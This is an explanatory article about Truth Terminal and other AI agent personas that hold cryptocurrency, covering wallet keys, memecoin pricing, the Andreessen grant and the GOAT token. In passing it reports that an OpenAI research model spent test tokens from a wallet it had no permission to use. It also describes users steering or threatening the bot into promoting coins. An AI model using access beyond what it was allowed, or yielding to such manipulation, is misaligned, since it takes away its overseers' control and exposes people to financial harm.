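# AI personas with crypto fortunes: Truth Terminal and the agent tokens that followed

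## Wallets, memecoins and what it means for an AI to hold money

Since 2024, several AI characters on social media have held cryptocurrency. The best known is Truth Terminal, which the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey launched on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. Truth Terminal is a persona, a public character that a language model plays under one name and account. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, a stranger created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) based on its jokes. A memecoin is a crypto token that is based on a joke or trend and gives its holders no claim on any income. People sent large amounts of GOAT to the persona's wallet.

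Within days there was talk of an AI millionaire. On 15 October, *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain-tracking company Arkham, was subtitled "The First AI Millionaire", although the wallet then held about 1.93 million GOAT and was worth roughly $656,000 in total. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, dated the actual million to 20 October, when GOAT reached $0.52. A year later the BBC ran the claim as a headline in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), which put the peak of the holdings at more than $66 million, in early 2025. Some doubted the story from the start. The Daily Dot disputed the idea that the bot was getting rich "all on its own", pointing out that the money came from memecoin traders' donations.

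Whether the claim is true depends on what it takes to move money out of a wallet, what part a model's output plays in that, and what the dollar figure measures.

### Keys and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, with copies on many computers. It records balances against addresses, not names. To move what an address holds, someone has to publish an instruction signed with the address's private key, which is a secret number. The computers running the blockchain can check that the signature fits the address without seeing the key. If it fits and the address holds enough, the transfer goes through, whether a person, a thief or a program produced the signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic research group, says that owning a bitcoin "simply means" being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the ledger.

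A private key is closer to cash than to a password, because whoever has it can spend the funds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls it a bearer asset, unlike the credentials of an ordinary web service, which the service can limit or revoke. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI research model used a publicly available recovery phrase to spend test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026).

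Because the key is only a number, an operator can give it to a program and keep a copy, and nobody reading the ledger could tell. Losing the only copy means losing the funds. Banks can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that normally no one can do this on a blockchain. As exceptions, it notes that the issuers of some dollar-pegged tokens can freeze them and that Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, once rolled back its ledger.

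A wallet is an address and the means of moving the funds it holds. Wallets differ mainly in how many parties must approve a transfer. A single-key wallet needs only one signature, while a multisignature wallet needs signatures from a set number of its keys, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key or one program's mistake cannot empty it. Marino and Juels suggest multisignature wallets as a guardrail for AI, with humans or more trusted programs among the signers. Newer wallets run on code that can also enforce spending limits, lists of approved recipients and temporary keys that expire. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends such controls, plus human approval above a threshold, because simply holding a key is "a poor fit for autonomous agents". A spending limit restrains a program only while someone else has the power to change the limit.

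In a platform-run wallet, a company keeps the keys and signs transactions on the customer's instructions. This restores some of a bank's protections, since the company can refuse or freeze a payment, but the customer must again trust the company. The standard example of that risk is the collapse of the exchange Mt. Gox in 2014. At the other extreme, some projects lock the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the key.

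### From text to a transfer

A language model takes in text and produces text, so writing "send five coins to this address" does not by itself move any money. Someone must first connect the model to software that reads its output, recognises a payment request, builds the transaction, signs it with a key and publishes it. A language model connected to tools that let its output cause actions, such as posts or payments, is called an agent. The key is usually stored in the surrounding software and need never appear in the model's input.

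Ready-made tools for connecting an agent to a wallet are easy to find. Marino and Juels mention AgentKit, from the crypto exchange Coinbase, whose slogan is "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". But a developer has to switch the connection on. ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has no trading in its core. Developers add it through optional plugins, as *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes, so two agents built on the same framework may differ in whether they can spend anything.

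An agent's access to a wallet can range from none to full control. Some agents can only read the ledger, some draft transactions for a person to sign, and others sign by themselves, either within set limits or without any. The level of access does not depend on how intelligent the model is. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) notes that in ordinary share trading, a read-only research agent cannot place an order, while an agent with order permission can create a loss immediately "even when its forecast is unchanged". Trading by agents has now reached the mass market. In July 2026 the American broker Robinhood reported that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts that let agents trade, holding more than $100 million in total.

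In October 2024, Truth Terminal was near the bottom of this range. Arkham's article first describes how a user prompted the bot "to create a wallet" but later says that it relied on human intermediaries to do so. Steve Newman, who wrote about the story in his newsletter amistrongeryet the day after it went viral, presumed that Ayrey had made the wallet, since the program could post on Twitter but had no way to open an account anywhere. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its funds, which Lazar thought was pointless because it could "only act through Ayrey".

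With other agents, it can be very hard to tell from outside whether the software makes its own trades. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent AI investment projects, four of which had public wallet addresses that showed every trade. Even for those four, they could not establish whether software had started the trades or a person had signed them by hand.

### How a token gets a price

Anyone can make a token about an AI persona without the persona's consent. A launch platform is a service that creates a token and its market in a few steps. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) recorded 200,443 new tokens in 88.3 hours, or about 38 a minute, on Pump.fun, one of the largest launch platforms, which runs on the Solana blockchain. An agent token is a token marketed around a particular AI agent, and it may come from the agent's operator or from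 somebody the operator has never met.

A token that is a minute old has no crowd of buyers and sellers haggling over it, so a formula sets the price instead. The usual arrangement is a liquidity pool: a pair of reserves held in a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. Suppose the pool has x tokens and y dollars. Anyone may put in dollars and take out tokens, or the reverse, provided that (fees aside) the product of the two reserves stays the same:

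x · y = k

The price of a very small trade is y/x. Buyers add dollars and remove tokens, which pushes the price up, and sellers push it down. Since x equals k/y, the price also equals y²/k, so doubling the dollars in the pool quadruples the price.

Pump.fun uses the same rule from the moment a token launches. According to *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026), a new token starts with no real money behind it, so the platform puts imaginary starting reserves into the formula to give the token a price before anyone has bought it. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives this price as (v + s)²/k, where v is the imaginary reserve of SOL (Solana's own currency) and s is the SOL that buyers have put in. Early buyers therefore pay far less than later ones for the same token. Once s reaches a fixed threshold, the token "graduates" and the real reserves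 move to an ordinary pool.

*The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) found that under 2% of Pump.fun tokens graduated even on the best day of the last three months of 2024, the period of the GOAT craze. Virtuals, a launch platform specialising in AI agents, works similarly, and people had launched more than 17,000 agents on it by September 2025.

### Paper value and realised value

News reports about tokens nearly always quote the market capitalisation, which is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The paper value of one person's holding is the same price multiplied by the number of tokens they hold. The realised value is the amount they get when they sell, which can be much lower.

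For example, a token might have a supply of 1 billion and trade only in a pool of 10 million tokens and $1 million, so k is 10 million times 1 million, or 10 trillion. The price is $0.10 and the market capitalisation is $100 million. A holder with 10 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper, then sells them all. The pool now has 20 million tokens, so it must have $500,000 for the product to stay at 10 trillion. The seller receives the other $500,000, and the price falls to $500,000 divided by 20 million, or $0.025.

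The table gives this sale and two other trades, each starting from the same pool and ignoring fees.

| | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | $1,000,000 | $0.10 | $100 million |
| After someone sells 10 million tokens | 20 million | $500,000 | $0.025 | $25 million |
| After all other holders sell their 990 million tokens | 1 billion | $10,000 | $0.00001 | $10,000 |
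| After someone buys $1 million worth | 5 million | $2,000,000 | $0.40 | $400 million |

The sale removed $500,000 from the pool and cut the market capitalisation by $75 million. If everyone outside the pool tried to sell, their tokens, worth $99 million on paper, would fetch $990,000 in total. A single purchase for $1 million would add $300 million to the market capitalisation, but holders could not collectively cash out that $300 million.

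The larger a holding is relative to the pool, the more its paper value overstates what it would sell for. Selling n tokens into a pool of x tokens brings in x/(x + n) of their paper value. A holding as large as the pool's own token reserve would sell for half its paper value, and one a hundredth that size would sell for about 99%.

Newman gives a starker example, in which he issues 150,000,001 units of a currency called Stevecoin and gets a friend to buy one for a dollar. The market price is now $1, so Newman's remaining 150 million coins are worth $150 million on paper. With no liquidity pool and no second buyer, he could probably get nothing for them. He picked the number because GOAT's market capitalisation was then $150 million, which some readers had taken to mean that a bot had made $150 million.

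That argument rules out the $150 million figure, but not entirely the claim that Truth Terminal was a millionaire. Its 1.93 million GOAT were only about a five-hundredth of the supply, and selling that many in a pool like the one above would have brought in 84% of their paper value. Lazar, writing on 25 October with the price around $0.70, guessed that enough people were trading GOAT for the bot to "realize a good chunk" of its fortune. Selling in real markets also lowers the price less than selling into a single pool, because a popular token trades in several places and a patient holder can sell in small lots while new buyers arrive. So Truth Terminal's first million dollars in GOAT could plausibly have been sold for close to that amount, as long as buyers kept coming. The later, much larger figures are more doubtful. Walker's article itself gives two different peaks for the wallet, about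 $50 million and more than $66 million.

Yu and colleagues tracked 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of eleven AI projects on Solana, counting both realised gains and paper gains on unsold tokens. At the peak, the holders had a combined gain of more than $2.4 billion, but buyers did not keep coming, and by the end of February 2026 the holders had a combined loss of $191.7 million.

Paper wealth can also come from gifts, which require no financial decision by the model. Anyone can send tokens to a public address, and someone who has just created a billion of them can give away 1% at almost no cost. In the worked example, that gift would make the recipient a millionaire on paper. According to Walker, people give memecoins to public figures hoping that the recipients will promote the coins. Newman's sources gave a similar account of the roughly $300,000 in GOAT that he saw reported, saying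 that it had come from strangers and that none of it was profit from trading Andreessen's bitcoin.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Saying that an AI "has" money doesn't distinguish between who chose the words, who could sign transfers, who could stop or replace the agent, and who legally owned the assets. These can be different people.

The AI's posts matter because a memecoin depends on attention, and one post from the right account may move more money than the wallet contains. The posts are rarely the model's work alone. Somebody trained the model and wrote its instructions, strangers send it messages that steer its replies, and a person may choose among several drafts. Truth Terminal cannot post without Ayrey's input, though he told Walker that he tries to pick the answer closest to what the AI intends.

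Establishing who can sign for a wallet means finding every copy of the key and every login that can trigger a payment. If an agent signs its own transfers but its operator keeps a spare key, the agent has at most shared control.

An operator who cannot touch the wallet may still be able to switch off the server or put a different model behind the same name, perhaps without the followers noticing. Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. In their view, a wallet automates payments, so a human need not approve each one, but it does not make the agent smarter or harder to shut down. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a design intended to make replacement harder by computing an agent's neural-network weights from its private key, so that the blockchain rejects a substitute. Whoever runs the machine can still halt the agent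 or seize it.

Holding the key to a wallet does not necessarily make someone the legal owner of the money in it, since a thief with the key can spend money that belongs to someone else. Lazar's summary of the position in 2024 was that an AI agent counts, both legally and morally, as software operated by the person who deploys it. Ayrey hopes this will eventually change. Walker reports that Ayrey has set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that is to own Truth Terminal's wallets until AIs can own property themselves.

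## Truth Terminal and the $50,000 bitcoin grant

Andreessen sent the bitcoin to Truth Terminal in July 2024, when the account was about three weeks old and three months before the GOAT memecoin appeared. Whether he gave the money to a bot or to Andy Ayrey depends partly on how Ayrey built the persona and how its posts reached the public.

### Infinite Backrooms

Ayrey began experimenting with Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's language model, when it came out in early 2024. Anthropic trains Claude to behave as a polite assistant and to refuse some requests. Ayrey told the online magazine Pirate Wires that he wanted to get past this polite manner because he thought language models could produce new ideas by recombining old ones. Claude would not help with drug recipes, but it would talk at length about sex, consciousness and disappearing into the void, and its answers grew stranger the more he pushed.

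To free up his evenings, Ayrey automated the conversation by setting two copies of Claude to talk to each other without end. On 19 March 2024, he announced Infinite Backrooms, a website for the transcripts. He had primed one copy with talk of self-awareness and prompted the other to imitate a computer. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events, adds that his script told the models to let their imagination run free in a safe environment, gave them a "safeword" and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous, which he never did. Ayrey had therefore encouraged strange output without specifying what kind.

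The site grew to about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey estimated that a third of them drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. The later essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains such drift as feedback. Each copy's output becomes the other's input, so a slight lean towards spiritual talk, too small to notice in one answer, grows over a long exchange.

That may explain the Buddhism, but in one conversation the two Claudes invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. They composed "Goatse Gospels" in which gazing at the image brings spiritual insight. Ayrey thought this "quite a sticky meme". He wrote a paper about religions invented by language models, with Claude Opus as co-author, and used the gospels as its main case. The models had produced the text, but Ayrey selected and developed it.

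### A clone trained on refusals

Truth Terminal is a different model from the two Claudes. Ayrey wanted an AI clone of himself that could keep talking to Claude in his place. He made it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of text so that its output resembles that text. He used his own conversations with Claude.

Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he "fucked up the code", which oversampled the messages that had made Claude refuse until they made up most of the training data. For example, if 5 of every 100 messages had provoked a refusal and the code copied each of those 20 times, they would become 100 messages against 95 ordinary ones, just over half of the data. Ayrey had hoped for a clone with his curiosity and self-reflection, but the model behaved like an attention-seeking teenage version of him who had grown up on the forums of the early 2000s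 and was fond of the Goatse Gospels.

He had given a looser explanation nearer the time. Siwei Guai Guai (2024), in *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, reported that he thought he might have oversampled certain material, including internet subcultures and Spider Jerusalem, the journalist in the comic *Transmetropolitan*. The two explanations are compatible, as both trace the persona's manner to its training data.

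Accounts differ on which model he fine-tuned. Siwei Guai Guai, writing on 20 July 2024, named the base version of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant. The reconstruction *Truth Terminal* names Llama 3.1 instead, but Meta released that model on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post and two weeks after the grant. Ayrey may have switched to it later, but the account cannot have been running on it during the negotiation with Andreessen.

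A third version comes from the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, whose entry *Truth Terminal* (2024) describes the persona as one of Ayrey's Claude bots. This probably comes from confusing Truth Terminal with Infinite Backrooms, since Claude was the persona's most frequent conversation partner. In this account, Ayrey also fine-tuned Claude on material from rough corners of the internet before the Backrooms began. But Ayrey himself describes steering Claude with prompts, and Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so an outsider could not have retrained it on their own hardware. Llama 3 70B is the best-supported candidate for the model behind the June and July posts.

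The size of the training set is less certain. According to the reconstruction, it contained about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations plus Ayrey's paper. Ayrey told Agnew it was "maybe 500 megabytes" in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. If both figures were right and the data was plain text, the average conversation would have been about a million characters long, longer than most novels. One figure may have been miscopied from the other, and Ayrey's is the better one to use.

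His recollections of dates are unreliable, however. Pirate Wires dates both the idea for the clone and the opening of the X account to July, and reports that the negotiation with Andreessen was under way within the account's first week. Know Your Meme dates the first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", to 17 June, and Andreessen's first public exchange with the account to 8 July, three weeks later.

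### How a post got out

The model worked in a simulated command line. When it wrote "twitter post" followed by a message in quotation marks, the surrounding software could send the message to X. The reconstruction *Truth Terminal* reproduces one of its prompts, which warned the model that it sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and told it that the posting command was its best friend. Ayrey also fed replies from X back into the model and gave it a memory of earlier exchanges, so anyone who wrote to the account could influence what it posted next.

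A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different continuations. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, finds the salient parts and works his way down "into branches of novelty", meaning that he has the model write several continuations, picks one and lets the model go on from there. Someone who picks one of five continuations at each of four steps has chosen one of 625 possible paths, even though the model wrote every word.

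Such choices can make a comic persona seem much funnier. If one draft in twenty is funny, a batch of thirty has about a 79% chance of containing at least one funny draft. A reader who sees only the published post cannot tell how many drafts were produced.

Ayrey was open about supervising the account. In mid-July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, he also said that the bot's "tweets are its own" and that he filtered them beforehand for "isms and infohazards", meaning prejudice and information that causes harm when it spreads. Lazar adds that the filter let sexual content through and that Ayrey chose which posts the bot would answer.

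By October, Ayrey was saying that he had the account's login but did not write posts, and that he had deleted only two, both showing the goatse image, according to Ettinger's Daily Dot article *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*. Two deletions are weak evidence that he rarely intervened, because someone who reviews posts before they go out has little need to delete them afterwards.

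Even so, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the summary of a podcast by the two founders of the venture capital firm a16z, called the bot an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. This is a fair description of how the posts were worded, since nobody has shown that Ayrey wrote the jokes, and he could not have predicted most of them. But he decided what the bot posted, when, and in reply to whom, and he could change the code or switch the model off. The reconstruction's statement that the bot posted autonomously from 17 June contradicts what Ayrey said at the time.

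Ignoring Ayrey's selection of outputs can lead to odd conclusions about the model. According to the reconstruction, the account posted nothing about goatse until early July. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and by 8 July it had started posting about goatse and did not stop. The reconstruction compares this to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A more ordinary explanation is that Ayrey's taste changed, or that people began asking the bot different things. Goatse was in the training data from the start and Ayrey was choosing among the outputs, so either change would have produced the same pattern of posts.

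### The negotiation

Ayrey asked the model what it would do with $5 million and posted the answer. It began with stocks, property and an AI lab devoted to "existential hope". The last items were a large party and a film about the "goatse singularity", an event the persona kept predicting. On 8 July Andreessen shared Ayrey's post and added "FREE @truth_terminal".

The account replied with a bigger budget, saying that with $5 billion it would put $1 billion each into an AI lab, a biology lab and an investment fund for freaks, and spend $2 billion on land for planting forests. It also proposed to buy Andreessen. Ayrey immediately announced that he had prepared a bitcoin wallet for the bot. According to Siwei Guai Guai, Andreessen had not yet offered anything.

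The account then posted that it and Andreessen were discussing "buying me and releasing me". It said it did not want to be bought and asked instead for a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions, which were to make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate the goatse singularity. Andreessen replied that he had thought it wanted to buy him. The account backed down and suggested that he instead take on an obligation to release it, or an equally good model, as open source.

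Andreessen then proposed a grant instead of an investment. An investor gets a share of the project or a claim to repayment, and the giver of a grant gets neither. He asked what the bot needed, and the account posted a list:

| Item | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| A processor (CPU) of its own | No price given |
| "AI tunings", or further training | $10,000–$15,000 |
| "Financial security", in case it could no longer earn | $20,000–$30,000 |
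| A stipend for its creator | "a little bit of money" |

The two priced items come to between $30,000 and $45,000, so the $50,000 grant left at least $5,000 for the processor and for Ayrey. The model ran on servers rented from Amazon, and the processor was supposed to give it control of its own hardware. This plan was doubtful, because a model with 70 billion weights normally runs on several graphics processors and would be very slow on an ordinary CPU.

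The account also described a plan for a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. It explained that this would allow only those with a genuine interest in the project to "sabotage" it later. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a bitcoin address. He has since described the grant as unconditional, so nobody was bound to spend the money as the list proposed.

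The model's later output suggests that it was not following much of a plan either. Its messages to Ayrey on 11 July included a wish for a yacht and, after he answered that $50,000 would not buy one, a question about whether there were any for less. Andreessen remarked that there was nothing wrong with wanting a yacht. In another conversation with Ayrey, after days of public talk about its release, the model produced the opinion that releasing it completely would be a bad idea for now.

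### The transfer

Andreessen sent 0.86643115 BTC, which implies a price of about $57,700 per bitcoin if the grant was exactly $50,000. Some sources date the transfer to 9 July and others to 10 July, perhaps because evening in California is already the next day in Asia and New Zealand. The gift was worth the reported $50,000 because, unlike the millions in memecoins that came later, it could be sold without moving the price, given how much bitcoin is traded.

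Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the grant on through a series of other wallets. The blockchain records these transfers, but not who made them or why. They don't by themselves show that anyone spent the money, because people can move bitcoin between their own addresses. There was also a good reason to move it, since the first address was public and Conor Grogan, a director at Coinbase, had offered after the grant to help the bot generate a wallet securely.

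Ayrey, or someone he trusted with the key, almost certainly made the onward transfers, not the bot. Andreessen later said that Ayrey had given the bot a bitcoin wallet and access to it. But in October, three months after the transfer, Ayrey was still only planning the software that would let the bot see its wallet's balance and act on it. The bot is therefore very unlikely to have routed bitcoin through a chain of addresses in July. The reconstruction *Truth Terminal* describes the funds as going to Ayrey's wallet.

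### A grant to a bot or to a man

In October, when the memecoin made the July grant famous, *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), an article from the crypto news site Protos, called the popular version of the story fake news. It argued that Andreessen "knew, of course," that he was donating to Ayrey, who controlled the bot and could terminate it at any moment. In Protos' account, the two men played up a good storyline for social media, and crypto traders believed it.

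Andreessen gave his account on the a16z podcast that month. The version compiled by zhouzhou (2024), in *a16z Talks GOAT*, was translated into Chinese and back into English, so its wording is unreliable, but its substance is clear enough. Andreessen first thought of sending the bot a term sheet, the outline of an investment, but decided that a random bot was not worth investing in. He agreed on a research grant with it instead. He said that this was equivalent to sending the money to Ayrey, but that he had negotiated with the bot.

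That account matches most of what Protos claimed, including that the money went to Ayrey and that Andreessen knew it. It also fits his firm's practice, since he said on the podcast that a16z had been giving small research grants to independent developers who experimented with language models. The Information described the gift as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project. Protos was slightly wrong only in writing that Andreessen had "invested in a human", because he acquired no stake.

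It is still disputed whether Andreessen really negotiated with the bot, and he had wondered about this himself. The podcast hosts recalled suspecting that Ayrey was just a very funny man writing the posts. Andreessen said Ayrey had sent him many background chat logs, which persuaded him that the model really did talk like that. One of the hosts also recalled months of private messages with Ayrey. The account was only about three weeks old at the time of the grant, so some of those messages, and some of the checking, must have come after the money was sent.

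The logs are decent evidence that a model produced the wording, but they don't show how much Ayrey steered the bargaining. He had asked the question that started it and had a wallet ready before there was an offer. He was also reviewing the bot's posts while it was asking for money that would come to him, including a stipend. The "negotiation with a bot" therefore had a human editor on the bot's side with an interest in the result. This doesn't mean that he was cheating Andreessen, who knew about his role and could afford the joke. Finding out how much difference Ayrey made would require seeing the replies he chose not to post.

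Andreessen's version is still partly right. He found the persona funny, and without its posts he would have had little reason to send money to a web designer in New Zealand he did not know. The model's text helped cause the payment even though the model could not receive it. Ayrey similarly told Agnew that the sheer force of the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and that he was no longer sure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot as a whole.

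Andreessen's account of the first purchase has the same ambiguity. In his telling, the model could not make images, so it negotiated with Ayrey to build it an image-generation tool for $1,000. Ayrey both received the fee and was the person through whom the model had to pay it.

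## The GOAT memecoin and the effect of the bot's endorsement

For three months after the grant, Truth Terminal continued posting jokes and prophecies about goatse. Users kept replying to the bot, hoping to qualify to buy the token it had proposed during the negotiation. Squiffs writes in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that their interest steadily faded until somebody made GOAT on 10 October 2024.

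### Three hours in October

*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the online forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed timeline. Its clock times have no time zone, so the gaps between events are more reliable than the dates.

At 10:11 pm on 10 October, the persona posted about a new species of goatse called Goatseus Maximus, a pun on "gluteus maximus". It added, "I'm going to keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence". Someone almost immediately created a token with that name. Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* identifies the creator only by a Pump.fun username, EZX7c1, and CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) puts the cost of creating the token at under $2. By 11:17 pm, a crypto enthusiast on X had linked the token to the bot. Several users replied to the bot with the token's Solana address and the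 words "Manifestation complete".

At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy any. Twelve minutes later the account posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana", adding that the meme was funny and had people excited. Know Your Meme dates this post to 10 October and CoinDesk to 11 October, which a difference in time zones would explain.

*An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, published by Blockworks, called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". This seems inconsistent with the timeline, in which Andy Ayrey, the bot's operator, asked it the question directly. Ayrey's summary on 13 October, which ForkLog reproduces, left out his question and said that someone else had made the token and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". He has denied creating GOAT, and there is no good evidence that he did.

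Squiffs reports that people who had bought GOAT also quickly coaxed the bot into discussing it. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he could choose from promoted a coin. Replies from X already went into the model's input, and a model continuing a page of talk about coins will probably write about coins. This explains the promotion without any retraining, although CoinDesk reported that the bot absorbed the holders' messages into its training data.

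Popular accounts soon claimed that Andreessen was behind the token. On 15 October he wrote that he had not helped to create GOAT, played no role in it and did not own any, DL News reported. The bot had pitched its token idea before he sent the grant money, but the podcast summary *Truth Terminal*, which his firm published a week after his denial, still said that the grant had prompted the bot's ambition to launch a token.

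### The price of GOAT

Nearly all of GOAT's one billion tokens were in circulation from the start, so the price in dollars is also the market capitalisation in billions. Pump.fun's formula set the starting value of the whole supply at about $4,000. CoinDesk put the token's value at just over $1.8 million before the bot began posting about it. On 16 October it was worth $300 million, about 165 times as much.

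GOAT's price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. A month later the token had lost more than half its value, McGrath (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Ew*. Its market value later fell below $80 million, according to MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart* (2025), and then to $14.1 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* (2026), which lists the token at 99% below its peak.

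| Date | Market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 11 October, before the endorsement | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 14 October | $150 million | Protos |
| 15 October | $225 million | Protos |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| 23 October | $611 million | Know Your Meme |
| 17 November | About $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December | $510 million | McGrath |
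| 4 September 2025 | $78.8 million | MarketBeat |
| 2026 | $18.9 million and $14.1 million, on different days | CoinMarketCap, CoinGecko |

The endorsement does not explain the November peak well, because the peak came five weeks later. Memecoins as a group were rising then, adding $41 billion in market capitalisation after Donald Trump's re-election on 5 November, according to McGrath. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens of AI investment agents also tended to peak together, before falling by 93% on average, and that early buyers profited at the expense of later ones.

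Ergin cites Arkham data on an early buyer who paid $58,000 for 1.5% of the GOAT supply and made $7.5 million. The purchase came to 15 million tokens, almost eight times as many as Truth Terminal's wallet held, at an average of about $0.004 each. That price implies a market capitalisation of $3.9 million at the time, so the trader probably bought within hours of the endorsement.

### Tokens in exchange for attention

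Truth Terminal received its GOAT as gifts. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes how traders coaxed a Solana address out of the chatbot and sent it nearly two million tokens. Promoters of other coins followed, and within two weeks of GOAT's launch the wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them worthless. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone could see what the famous bot held, so sending it a few tokens was a cheap way to advertise a coin, and the bot might mention the coin too.

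Some traders searched the Infinite Backrooms transcripts and found an outline for a coin called SCOOP, in which a character named Tim asked to hold half of the supply. They created the coin and sent half of the supply to Truth Terminal. That share was worth more than $7 million on paper that morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

Others tried to persuade the bot to promote tokens. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

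Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot 'Truth Terminal' Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* (2024), which credits Arkham, gives a competing account in which the bot made its money by trading, turning $20,000 into more than $500,000. But the article describes a gift rather than an investment. People had sent the wallet several memecoins, including a counterfeit GOAT, which the bot supposedly sold for $20,000 worth of the real token. The bot could not sign transactions, so if the swap took place, someone with the key must have made it.

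Holding the gifted tokens without trading could also explain the whole 25-fold gain from $20,000 to $500,000. The wallet's 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth $20,000 when the token's market capitalisation was about $10 million, a level it passed in its first few days. They would have been worth $500,000 at about $260 million, which it passed between 15 and 16 October.

### Fartcoin

GOAT's success led traders to look for more material. The Defiant's *Fartcoin Is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar* reports that they launched Fartcoin on 18 October from a Backrooms conversation that laid out a complete plan for it, including an "Initial Fartcoin Offering". The Defiant credits the plan to Truth Terminal, but CoinDesk reports that the token's official website links the token to a log of two copies of Claude talking to each other. CoinDesk also distinguishes the origin of the idea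 from the person who created the token, who is unidentified.

Fartcoin fell by more than 30% in a day in late October, but its market value passed $1 billion on 19 December and reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Its holders had sent some to Truth Terminal, and this gift became worth far more than the bot's GOAT. When The Defiant checked, the wallet was worth $38 million, with Fartcoin its second-largest holding and GOAT only $1.5 million.

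The same bot supported both GOAT and Fartcoin, but their prices did not move together. On the day Fartcoin's market value first passed $1 billion, GOAT was down about 60% from its peak. The bot's support may have helped both coins get started, but it did not keep GOAT's price up.

### Russell

The clearest case of a mention moving a price is a much smaller one. On 23 October 2024, Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, asked Truth Terminal on X whether it needed its own wallet. The bot replied that Armstrong should first tell everyone about Russell, and asked what species Russell was. Russell is Armstrong's dog, and someone had already made a memecoin named after him.

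Hoang (2024), in *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After "Terminal of Truths" Mention*, reported that the coin rose 600% and its market capitalisation briefly passed $10 million. Within a few hours, the market capitalisation had fallen back to $1.9 million. The LessWrong reconstruction dates the episode to 21 October and gives a rise of only 30%, but the timestamps of the trades support Hoang's date.

*Crypto Traders Apparently Spam Truth Terminal Into Pumping Coin* (Alpher, 2024) reproduces an X user's timeline of trades around one of the bot's posts. At 01:33:49 UTC, one address made the largest purchase of the coin in days. The bot's post appeared at 01:35:21, and the address sold at 01:36:53. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) traced a different address, which spent $7,500 about two minutes before the post and made a $20,000 profit over the next two hours. The two addresses may belong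 to different traders or to the same one.

Ayrey confirmed that people had spammed the bot with the word "Russell" until it picked the word up. This explains why the bot chose that subject, but not why someone bought the coin a minute and a half before the post. The buyer may have seen Armstrong's question and bet that the bot would answer it soon. Someone may also have seen the reply before it was posted, though no evidence of a leak has emerged. Arkham found that the same trader had bought and sold the coin a week earlier at a small loss, which looks more like repeated gambling than inside knowledge.

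### A warning shot?

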